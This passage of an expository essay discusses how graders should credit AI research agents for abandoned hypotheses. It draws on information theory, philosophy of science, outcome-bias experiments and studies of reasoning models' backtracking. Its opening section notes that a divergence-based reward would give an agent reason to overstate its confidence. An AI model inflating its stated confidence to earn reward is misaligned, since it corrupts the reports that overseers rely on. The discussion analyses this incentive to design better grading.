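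### Whose beliefs the credit depends on

How much information a result provides depends on what the agent already believed. The same clean sediment sample has a divergence of 1.00 bit for an agent that gave runoff an even chance and 3.32 bits for an agent that was 90% sure. If the evidence justified only a 50% chance, the overconfident agent would receive more than three times as much credit for the same dead end. If training rewarded divergence, the agent would also have a reason to overstate its confidence. Expected gain would instead give the overconfident agent less credit, because it expects to learn only 0.47 bits from the test.

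The posterior can be wrong as well as the prior. An agent that misreads 80 micrograms as 0.08, and so rejects the true cause, moves its probabilities exactly as far as one that reads a clean report correctly. If credit is measured by the agent's own beliefs, the misreading earns 1.00 bit. An agent that sampled upstream and rejected runoff, without realising that its result was uninformative, earns the same. The credit is useful only if the grader works out what the evidence justified, which requires the checks used in validity-based grading. Agarwal and colleagues checked tests of 175 hypotheses from one dataset by hand, and judged over 98% of the experiments valid and 98% faithfully implemented. But the agent was analysing a ready-made table with code, and such a test is much easier to inspect than a field sample.

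AutoDiscovery's formula also gives the model's estimate before the test the same weight as its estimate after it, however good the test was. If the model initially rates a hypothesis 9 to 1 likely to be true, a perfect refutation should reduce its probability to zero, but with ten samples the formula gives 0.45. Sampling the model more often would make the estimate steadier without adding any evidence about the hypothesis.

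Even an accurate measure of the model's surprise would show only what was new to the model. River ecologists might already know that a certain pesticide breaks down within days, so that a clean riverbed proves little. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit and aim to extend the model's knowledge, because they expect models' knowledge to roughly match people's soon. Rediscovery may be worth some credit when an agent is learning a field, but it is mostly waste for a river authority that pays for the tests.

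### Information that changes no decision

A result can be informative and still make no difference to anyone. Decision theorists measure usefulness by the *value of information*, which is how much better the best available action is expected to turn out if the decision-maker sees the result first:

value = average over results of (best expected payoff after the result) − best expected payoff now

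Suppose the river authority can either restrict the pesticide or leave it alone. A restriction costs 2 units and has a benefit of 10 if runoff is the cause and none otherwise. If the probability that runoff is the cause is 0.5, restricting has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the authority would restrict without any test. If it runs a perfect test first, it restricts only when the test confirms runoff, and the expected payoff is 0.5 × 8 = 4. A free test is therefore worth 4 − 3 = 1 unit.

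All of that value comes from the refutation, because confirming runoff would not change the authority's plan. Refuting it avoids the 2-unit loss from a useless restriction.

Once the agent has excluded runoff, a perfect test that separated the parasite from the counting change would provide 0.97 bits. The result would have no value to the authority, which would leave the pesticide alone either way. If the authority could also treat the fish for parasites, the same 0.97 bits might be very valuable. A grader therefore cannot judge how useful a result is to the authority from the number of bits alone.

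Some evidence suggests that finding more surprises does not necessarily mean finding more useful hypotheses. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, rewarding Bayesian surprise produced many more surprises than the other three rewards did, but people rated the resulting hypotheses about equally useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, usefulness averaged 0.79 with Bayesian surprise and 0.78 to 0.80 with the other rewards.

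In *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared AutoDiscovery with other agents on 40 datasets. A language-model judge scored each claim for how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to a simple first analysis. Only 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored well on both, compared with 12.3% for a plain coding agent and 24.5% for the researchers' own system, which weighs competing hypotheses before it makes a claim. On average, AutoDiscovery's claims added slightly more than the plain agent's but had weaker support. However, the researchers were evaluating a rival to their own system, and they allowed each agent only 40 runs of code per dataset, far fewer than the 500 hypotheses for which AutoDiscovery's search was originally tested.

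Value of information would be a better basis for credit where someone can list the possible actions and their payoffs, as the river authority can. In basic research, nobody knows which decisions a result may affect in twenty years, and a measure based only on today's decisions would give most of that research no credit. Bits of information are a reasonable substitute there, if the grader first asks whether the question was worth answering.

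## Judging a line of inquiry by what was known at the time

To judge whether an agent was right to take up a line of inquiry, a grader must consider only the evidence available when the agent chose it. Philosophers of science call an idea *pursuit-worthy* if it deserves further work, whether or not it proves true.

### Accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and *pursuing* it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, argue that these decisions have different standards. Suppose the fish in a river have died out, and a parasite is known to have wiped out those in a neighbouring river. That is weak evidence that a parasite killed the fish here, but a good reason to look for one. Scientists also work on ideas that they know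 to be false, such as the Ising model, a deliberately oversimplified account of how magnets work. Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis, argues that if a hypothesis would explain the facts well, that is mainly a reason to pursue it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of what to test as a problem of economy. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he imagined a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold. Peirce would have replied that he had no time to make gold. He considered the claim's improbability only as one factor in the economy of "money, time, thought". *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) also recommends starting with the simplest hypothesis, partly because investigators can eliminate it using the fewest resources if it is wrong.

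It can be right to test an unlikely hypothesis first if its test is cheaper. Suppose the sediment test costs 10 units, recounting the fish by the old method costs 2, and both tests are perfect. An agent that starts with the sediment test needs the recount only if runoff is not the cause, so it expects to spend 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 units to find the cause. An agent that starts with the recount expects to spend 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 units. Starting with the recount is the better choice, although it will lead to a dead end four times out of five.

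Peirce also valued hypotheses that would be useful if they failed. He borrowed the billiards term "leave", meaning where the balls lie after a shot. Comparing a wrong hypothesis with the facts may put the investigator in a good position to choose the next one.

Later philosophers proposed other signs of promise. Laudan suggested the rate at which a theory solves problems, and others have suggested its fertility in empirical work or its potential coherence. Duerr and Fischer treat the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits, which in a simple form is

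worth of pursuing a line = Σ P(result) × value(result) − cost

An unlikely hypothesis may be worth pursuing if the consequences of its being true would be important enough. Sometimes every likely result is valuable. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether they found the particle or excluded it. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer applies the same approach to experiments. Qualities such as precision, a clear signal and simplicity make an experiment worth running because they either increase what researchers can learn from it or reduce the resources it requires.

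Expected information gain covers only part of this comparison, because it leaves out cost and importance. Duerr and Fischer don't think evaluators can usually calculate the full comparison. They want people who know the field to weigh the considerations consistently. An evaluator who credits a hypothesis for simplicity in one case should not ignore simplicity in the next.

### Why the result should not change the credit

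An agent can base a choice only on what it knows, or can find out, when it chooses. If two agents have the same evidence and options and reason in the same way, their choices are equally good, even if one line of inquiry succeeds and the other fails. Giving the successful agent more credit for its choice would reward luck.

The evidence available to an agent includes whatever it could easily have looked up. Suppose the river authority's website reports that the farms stopped spraying three years before the fish declined. An agent that never checked the website can't defend the sediment test by saying it didn't know. The relevant evidence also changes as the inquiry proceeds. If the agent orders the same test again after a clean result, the grader should judge the decision to repeat it in light of that result.

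People find it hard to ignore results, even when they agree that they should. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

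Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Participants rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven also showed the bias in their ratings.

A second experiment, with 41 participants, found similar effects. It also tested whether the bias arises because an outcome draws attention to the arguments for or against a decision, and found that this explained only part of it. The third experiment used gambles, to make clear that the decision-maker had no hidden information. Forty participants rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Participants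 also thought less of people who took the sure money if the gamble would have paid off.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 participants that the physician knew nothing relevant that they didn't know, and excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. A small bias remained, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, and it also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence.

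In the fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose gambles for them. The fellow student drew one card from an ordinary deck and one from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, and each red card won $20 for each of them. Some participants read about a student who drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, so a student who lost both draws had made a better second choice than one who won both. Even so, when the student won both draws, thirteen participants became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and twelve less.

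The samples were small and consisted of students. However, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication of the first experiment with 692 online participants, also found that outcomes affected how people rated the quality of decisions. These studies don't show that language-model judges have the same bias, but a model trained on human judgements may well have learned it.

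Knowing the result can also distort a grader's view of what the evidence supported. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* found that people who learned how an event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely beforehand. They were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told. A grader who has read the clean laboratory report may therefore feel that runoff was always a poor guess.

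One remedy is to hide the result from the grader. A developer can cut the trajectory at the point where the agent chose to test runoff, give only the first part to one grader, and have another grader judge how the agent carried out the test. This is easier with a recorded trajectory than with a human career, though a language-model grader may still recognise a well-known case whose outcome was in its training data.

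### When results are evidence about the choice

One objection is that bad results can be a sign of bad choices. Baron and Hershey agree, if the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded may reasonably suspect that somebody made a poor decision. Their experiments therefore gave participants all the relevant information.

A recorded trajectory reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model may also use knowledge from training that it never writes down. If a model keeps choosing hypotheses without stating a reason and they keep turning out to be right, it is probably using information the grader doesn't have.

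A single result is usually weak evidence about the quality of a choice. Suppose that a grader thinks an agent is equally likely to be a good chooser, whose lines succeed 40% of the time, or a poor one, whose lines succeed 20% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the agent is a good chooser is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

The failure lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.43, but ten independent failures in a row would lower it to about 0.05. Results are therefore useful for auditing an agent or a grader over many inquiries, if somebody eventually learns the answers. They are much less useful for assigning credit to one decision, and they add nothing if the grader already knows the evidence, the options and the agent's reasoning.

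Results also show which probabilities to use next time. If runoff proves harmless in nine of the first ten rivers, 0.5 is probably too high a probability of harm for the eleventh. That is a reason to lower the prior, but it doesn't make the earlier tests unreasonable.

### Abandonment as a separate decision

An agent can start a line of inquiry for good reasons and leave it for bad ones, or the reverse. The green bridge was a poor hypothesis to explain the fish's disappearance, but an agent that drops it on learning that the bridge was painted a year after the fish had gone deserves some credit for stopping. An agent that had good grounds to test runoff may still be at fault if it abandons the test before the laboratory results come back.

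Whether to abandon a line of inquiry depends on what the next unit of effort could achieve there and elsewhere. Past effort matters only for what the agent learned from it. With the imperfect sediment assay, for example, one clean result leaves a 0.17 probability that runoff is the cause and a 0.33 probability that a change in the counting method is. If repeating the assay takes as much effort as a perfect recount, the agent should do the recount, even though runoff may still be the cause.

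Deciding whether to abandon a hypothesis is harder when its supporters can keep adjusting it. The philosophers of science Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, who both contributed to *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, disagreed about what to do in that case. Lakatos studied *research programmes*, series of theories that share a core of assumptions. When a result conflicts with the programme, its supporters keep the core and change the assumptions around it. In Lakatos's terms, the programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them prove correct. It is *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate results that its supporters already know. A rival should replace a degenerating programme if it is progressive and can also explain the old programme's successes.

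For example, after a clean sample, the river agent might suppose that the pesticide had broken down before anyone collected the mud. If so, the mud should contain breakdown products, which a laboratory can look for. If the laboratory finds none, the agent might suppose that a flood washed them away, and then that the pesticide kills fish at doses too small to detect. These changes let the agent keep the runoff hypothesis, but the last one makes it almost impossible to test.

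Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had given no rule for when to abandon a degenerating programme. Such a programme may recover, and if it is reasonable to wait for a while, it is hard to see why waiting a little longer would be unreasonable, and any deadline would be arbitrary. Lakatos accepted that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they were honest about its poor record.

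One of Lakatos's own examples supports the objection. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute the hypothesis. Scientists learned only in the twentieth century that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, with mass numbers 35 and 37.

Feyerabend's point is persuasive for science as a whole, which has no deadline. But an agent with a limited budget has fewer resources to test the parasite each time it tests runoff again. The grader only needs to ask whether the agent had a better use for its next test and whether it reported runoff as unresolved, not whether the runoff hypothesis might recover one day.

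### Premature abandonment in puzzles

In a puzzle with a known solution, a program can check whether an abandoned line could still have worked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, did this for 11,718 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The puzzles came from ZebraLogic, where the model has to arrange people and their attributes in a row of houses to fit a set of clues; the 24 Game, where it has to make 24 from four numbers; and PlanBench, where it has to find a sequence of actions, such as moves that stack blocks in a certain order.

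Another language model labelled what each step did, such as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis or rejecting one. A program then built a tree of the model's lines of reasoning and calculated whether a correct solution was still reachable from each point. Three of the failures that ARBOR detects concern abandoned hypotheses:

- *Branch abandonment*: the model leaves a hypothesis that can still reach a correct solution, even if it later returns.
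- *False rejection*: the model rejects such a hypothesis for a false reason.
- *Derive-after-prune*: the model derives something from a hypothesis that it has already rejected.

In one 24 Game, the numbers were 1, 7, 8 and 12. The model tried 12 × 2, which required making 2 from the other numbers. It computed 7 − 1 = 6, briefly turned to subtracting something else from 7, and then moved on to 12 − 8. The 12 × 2 approach would have worked, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

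The table gives the number of failures per 100 steps and the share of all attempts with at least one.

| Failure | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch abandonment | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 47% |
| False rejection | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 30% |
| Derive-after-prune | 0.34 | 2.62 | 0.18 | 56% |

The model often returned to hypotheses it had left without rejecting them, in 43% of cases on ZebraLogic, 71% on the 24 Game and 22% on PlanBench. It returned to wrongly rejected hypotheses in only 21%, 18% and 1.5% of cases, respectively. The model typically spent 21% of an attempt's tokens away from a hypothesis after abandoning it, and 37.5% after wrongly rejecting it. These figures overstate the waste, because some of that work may have been useful. Among attempts of similar length on the same task, neither abandoning a hypothesis nor wrongly rejecting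 one made a wrong answer noticeably more likely.

Deriving from a rejected hypothesis was usually wasted effort, because the rejection was correct in 91% of cases on ZebraLogic and 78% on the 24 Game. But when the rejection was wrong, the new derivation sometimes repaired the mistake. On ZebraLogic, it contributed to the final answer in 33% of these cases, compared with 1% when the rejection was right.

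The rates for abandonment are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as abandoning a workable hypothesis or subgoal. Li and colleagues say the text seldom shows whether the abandoned line could still have succeeded. Words such as "alternatively" are also a poor guide to premature abandonment, since half of the switches they marked left a line that was already a dead end. Penalising such words would discourage justified backtracking just as often.

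ARBOR also judges abandonment by whether the line could have succeeded, rather than whether the model had reason to expect success. This is fairer in a puzzle than at the river, because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. Even in a puzzle, though, it can be sensible to leave a workable line that would take too long to search. Giving up on 12 × 2 looks hasty after a few attempts but might not after fifty.

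Li and colleagues state that their method requires checkable answers and a finite set of possibilities, which excludes open-ended reasoning, mathematical proof and the work of most agents. A river investigation has no complete set of possible explanations to search, so no program can calculate whether runoff was still a workable line of inquiry. The findings may also be specific to the Qwen3 models, the only family Li and colleagues studied.

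### Unlikely lines in a community

Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a choice that looks poor for one investigator can be good for a group. If every scientist pursues the most promising approach, extra people add little to its chance of success, and if that approach fails, nobody is working on the alternative.

Suppose four agents investigate the river, and each agent working on the true cause has an independent 50% chance of establishing it. If all four work on runoff, the chance that at least one finds the true cause is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 0.47. If one agent moves to the parasite, the chance rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.59. With two agents on each line, it is 0.60.

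Rewarding each agent for its own success would discourage this split, because an agent has a 25% chance of success on runoff and a 15% chance on the parasite. But a fourth agent on runoff raises the group's chance of success by 3 percentage points, while the first agent on the parasite raises it by 15.

Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want credit for themselves may divide their work sensibly, because each has a better chance of being first on a less crowded approach. Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which defends the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In the example, if all four agents worked on runoff, each would have a 12% chance of being first, so one of them would do better to switch to the parasite, with a 15% chance. None of the others would then gain by switching, so the group would settle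 with three on runoff and one on the parasite, close to the best split.

The lone agent on the parasite will fail 85% of the time. A grader who understands the group's plan should expect this and not treat the failure as a sign of bad judgement. Not every unlikely line is worth pursuing, though. An agent that investigated the green bridge, with its one-in-a-thousand chance, would add less to the group's chance of success than a fourth agent on runoff. The value of a line also depends on what the other agents are doing. If all four switch to the parasite because each decides that somebody should try it, the group's chance of success falls to 0.28. The grader therefore has to know how the group divided the work, as well as what one agent did.

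### What a grader can check without an answer key

A grader who doesn't know what happened to the fish can still ask the agent to write down why it is starting a line of inquiry. A useful record gives a rough probability for the hypothesis, the time and resources the test needs, what would follow from each result, and the main alternative. The grader can compare these with the evidence so far. An entry such as "Runoff is likely because the farms spray upstream and the decline began in spraying season" gives the grader two facts to check, which "runoff is a promising direction" does not. Two competent graders may still disagree about whether 0.5 is a fair probability, so small differences in credit would mean little.

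The agent can also state a stopping rule before it sees the results, which makes it harder to invent a convenient standard later. At the river, the rule might be to take ten samples downstream of the farms and abandon the runoff hypothesis if at least nine are clean. The grader can judge in advance whether that result would justify abandoning the hypothesis, and can check afterwards whether the agent followed the rule. The agent should be free to depart from the rule for a good reason. If the third sample contains an unknown industrial chemical, it would be poor research to ignore the chemical and collect seven more samples to test for pesticide.

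Finally, the grader can check the reason for stopping against the record. If the reason is that the tests count against runoff, the grader checks whether the tests were competent. If it is that the recount is a better use of the budget, the grader compares costs and prospects, and if it is that the money ran out, the grader needs only the accounts. Some models may have to learn to give such reasons. In more than 80% of the cases where Qwen3-8B abandoned a workable hypothesis in ZebraLogic or the 24 Game, it never explicitly closed that line, which would leave a grader with no stated reason to assess.

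## What dead ends do to the answer, to later training and to other inquirers

A dead end can affect the agent still looking for an answer, a model that later trains on the trajectory, and other investigators of the same question. It may help one and harm another. Almost all the evidence comes from maths problems, puzzles and programming tasks, where researchers can check the answers and compare successful attempts with failed ones. In most of these tasks the model has all the facts from the start, so the experiments are better evidence about dead ends in reasoning than about tests that bring in new facts, like the sediment test at the river.

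### The failed-step fraction

The most detailed study of what dead ends do to the current answer is by Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They examined ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss 120B. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition maths problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned every trajectory into a graph of steps and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned branches. The *failed-step fraction* is

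failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

"Failed" here means only that the model abandoned the branch. If the river agent spends six of its twelve steps on runoff, its failed-step fraction is 0.5, even if it did nothing wrong.

Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, because hard problems lead to both more dead ends and more wrong answers, which would make dead ends look harmful even if they weren't. For all ten models, in both maths and science, attempts with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right. An attempt's length and the share of it spent reviewing earlier work predicted correctness less consistently. For Claude on maths problems, more review was even associated with better answers.

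The researchers then used the fraction to choose among attempts. Each model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 maths competition and at each science question. Picking the attempt with the lowest fraction raised accuracy on AIME by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick, even though the model that drew the graphs was never given the right answers.

Feng and colleagues present this as causal evidence, which is too strong, because choosing an attempt doesn't change anything in it. An attempt that happens to begin with the right approach will have few dead ends and probably a right answer, even if dead ends do no harm.

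### Cutting the dead end out

Feng and colleagues' editing experiment is a better test of cause. They took 80 wrong maths attempts by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-oss 120B, and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. They made one version that kept the branch, one that removed it, and one that replaced it with a short summary. The model then continued each version eight times. They did this for the first and last failed branches of every attempt, giving 11,520 continuations. The table shows the share that reached the right answer.

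| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek R1, replacing the branch with a summary kept about 85% of that gain at the first branch and 92% at the last. For GPT-oss, it kept about 81% at the last branch but only 17% at the first, and it isn't clear why. Feng and colleagues conclude that a long failed branch biases what the model does next, even after it has backtracked.

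However, all the edited attempts had ended in wrong answers, which probably exaggerates the harm. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success before a branch, and dead ends do no harm on average: half raise the chance to 40% and half lower it to 20%. Attempts with the second kind fail more often, so they are over-represented among failed attempts, and the average chance after a dead end in that sample is 28.6%. Cutting out the dead ends would then appear to gain 1.4 points. If dead ends instead left the model with a 60% chance or none, equally often, the apparent gain would be almost 13 points. Selection could therefore explain a little or most of the measured effect, depending on how much dead ends vary. Making the same edits to successful attempts would help show how much it explains.

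The choice of maths also matters, because a model that loses a failed approach to a maths problem can work it out again. If somebody deleted the sediment test from the river trajectory, the probability of runoff would go back from zero to 0.5, and the agent would have to run another test to recover the result. The summary is the more relevant condition for this kind of inquiry, because "the samples were clean" preserves the result without the pages of reasoning around it. In the maths experiment the summary never beat deletion, so knowing that an approach had failed gave the models no measurable advantage, whereas the river agent would run the test specifically to find out whether the runoff hypothesis fails.

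### Too much branching and too little

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, found that trajectories that go straight to a conclusion are often wrong too, which suggests that dead ends are not simply harmful. They converted attempts by five reasoning models into trees and trained a classifier to predict from a tree's shape whether the answer was right. For one DeepSeek model, the classifier was correct 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction from length alone and 50% for guessing.

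They then looked at which parts of the trees had influenced the classifier in 100 wrong responses from three tasks. Some trees had too many explorations or checks at a single point, or repeated the same step too often. Others ran almost straight from an early step to a much later one, or skipped several steps without any analysis. Both too much and too little branching were strongly associated with error. The typical shape also depended on the task. The DeepSeek model backtracked repeatedly to reach the later steps of maths problems, but its trees for general knowledge questions were short and hardly branched. A rule that rewarded a fixed amount of exploration would therefore suit only some tasks.

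Jiang and colleagues also used the classifier to pick the best of ten answers to hard programming problems. For the DeepSeek model, the classifier's picks were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a process reward model that multiplied its step scores. The comparison is a little unfair to the reward model, which was built for maths.

The tasks in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the river example. They test abduction, which is reasoning from observations to the explanation that would best account for them. The benchmark's 27 datasets include medical diagnosis, mystery stories and faults in computer systems. The researchers tested eight models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families, and another model scored each step of the models' written reasoning.

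Backtracking, expressions of doubt and new hypotheses were more common around the midpoint of reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers. Salimi and colleagues interpret this to mean that revisiting earlier steps accompanied failure more than it repaired it. But unresolved contradictions were already more common in wrong chains from the first steps, before the model had considered its final answer, so the later backtracking may be a symptom of that early trouble. The study also compared chains from the same dataset, not the same question, so harder questions could produce both the backtracking and the errors.

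The benchmark's measure is also limited because it uses the same narrow definition of backtracking as *CEDAR-GRPO*, so the river agent's turn to the parasite wouldn't count. Such backtracking was very rare in some models, with one case in 684 chains for GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers also checked only samples of the scoring model's output.

A model can have too few dead ends, as one part of the benchmark shows. The model must name the group behind a cyberattack from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which it receives over four to six turns, and it guesses after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Of the about 326 episodes that began with a wrong guess, only seven, or roughly 2%, ended with the right one. Frequent changes didn't help the smallest model, which changed its guess in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

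The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' extended reasoning for this task, which may have made the models less likely to change position. Still, the result agrees with Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that scientific agents seldom revised a belief after a refutation. A penalty for abandoned hypotheses would further reduce such models' incentive to revise their beliefs.

### Leaving a line too soon

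An apparent dead end may also be an approach that would have worked. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term *underthinking* for a model's repeated switching between approaches without developing any of them far enough. They studied two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek R1, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones and used 225% more tokens.

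More switching could simply mean that the model didn't understand the problem. To find out, Wang and colleagues split each wrong answer into its separate approaches and gave them to two other models together with the correct result. An approach counted as correct if at least one of these judges was fully confident that it could lead there. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such approach, often near the beginning. For each wrong answer, the researchers then calculated

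underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct approach / all tokens)

In one geometry problem, the first approach could have worked. The model abandoned it after 411 tokens and generated another 7,270 without solving the problem, which gives a score of 0.95. If no approach was correct, the score is zero, because the model had no good idea to abandon.

This measure relies on hindsight, because the judges had the answer when they decided whether an approach was promising and the model didn't. On a test with known labels, the judges were right only about 82% of the time. Many of the switches may also have been justified, as *ARBOR* found in its puzzles.

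Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the switching. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score. The researchers subtracted 3 from the scores of words that signal a switch, for the first 600 tokens of each new approach, which cut the odds of such a word by a factor of about 20. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% on the AIME 2024 competition, and by 0.6 and 1.5 points on the other two test sets. DeepSeek R1 gained only one point on AIME, from 73.8% to 74.8%. Telling DeepSeek R1 in the prompt to complete every idea lowered its score to 72.4%.

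Because the penalty applied to good and bad approaches alike, the gains suggest that these models switched too early on average, but they don't show that switching is bad. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports the same pattern in another family of models, with more premature switches on harder problems and in wrong answers. It also treats the ability to switch as essential. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

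These findings are compatible with Feng and colleagues' result. A model that stays with a workable approach abandons fewer branches and gets more answers right, while one that stays with a hopeless approach makes its dead end longer. A grader can't distinguish these cases by counting dead ends, so it has to judge each decision to abandon an approach.

### Dead ends as training material

The text of a dead end may be more useful to a model in training than to the model that wrote it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of the kind of training text they used. The numbers are 2, 3 and 5, the target is 10, and the player must use each number once. The search goes as follows:

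- It tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These give 13 or 7, so it backtracks.
- It tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 or 1, so it backtracks again.
- It tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. These add up to 10.

A conventional training example would contain only the last line, but a "stream of search" includes all three, dead ends and all. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training set held 500,000 searches by simple solving programs, and only 57% of them found a solution. A model trained from scratch on these searches was still 25% more accurate than one trained only on the best route to each answer. The researchers' explanation is that models are seldom trained on useful mistakes, so their own errors compound.

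The model also seems to have learned something about searching. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), researchers gave it the opening moves of an ideal solution, and it could find solutions from there even though its training had included no similar starting points.

A later study separated the habit of backtracking from the correctness of the example. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Countdown by reinforcement learning. The models started at a similar level, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and give up approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

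The researchers then gave the models a small amount of extra training, called *priming*, before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, and different sets showed different habits:

| Priming examples for Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as real examples | About 30–35% |
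| Correct solutions with backtracking, checking, subgoals and working backwards from the target | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with the same habits | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler shows that longer text alone didn't produce the gain. The last row matters most for dead ends because none of its examples reached the right answer. Llama's gain there apparently came from the way of working in the examples.

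Priming is specific to the game, so the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical text. They selected web documents that contained the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then reached about the same level as Qwen on Countdown. Llama improved only to a limited extent with a control set of the same size made from documents that showed little sign of the habits.

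Neither study rewarded dead ends. In the 2025 experiment, rewarding success at the game was enough to strengthen backtracking and checking in the models primed with all four habits, though these models used subgoals and worked backwards less often. Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. On this account, the examples introduced the habits, and the outcome reward then reinforced those that helped the models succeed.

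Training on wrong solutions was safe in Countdown because a program later scored every answer, so any bad habits the model had picked up would have reduced its reward. An inquiry whose answer nobody can check has no such scoring. A failed attempt at Countdown also contains many correct rejections, because it is easy to see that 8 × 35 is 280 and that this is too high. Failed river investigations would include some in which an agent rejected the true cause because of a unit error, and nothing in later training would correct a model that learned to misread laboratory reports in the same way. The experiments also involved only small models and arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to scientific work.

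These results are consistent with the editing experiment, because removing a failed branch changes what a model reads while it answers one question, whereas training on the branch changes how the model behaves on later questions. A developer can therefore keep the full trajectory as training material and give the working agent a summary.

### Dead ends that others repeat

Other investigators benefit from a dead end only if they hear about it. In a model by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, firms competing for the same innovation keep their dead ends secret, because each gains when a rival wastes time on a line of research that can't succeed. The rivals then repeat work that another firm has already done.

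To see how large such a loss might be in the river example, suppose two consultancies compete to report the cause, and each plans to start with the perfect sediment test, which costs 10 units. If the first finds runoff, it announces the result and wins. If it finds clean mud, it can stay silent and start investigating the parasite while its rival spends 10 units on the same test. There is a 50% chance that runoff is not the cause, so secrecy wastes 5 units on average. With ten consultancies, the expected waste is 45 units if the other nine would otherwise have learned the result in time to skip the test. The delay to the river's recovery is a further loss.

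A developer who runs many agents can avoid this by giving them a shared record. But if the developer rewards each agent for finding the answer first, the agents face the same incentive as the firms.

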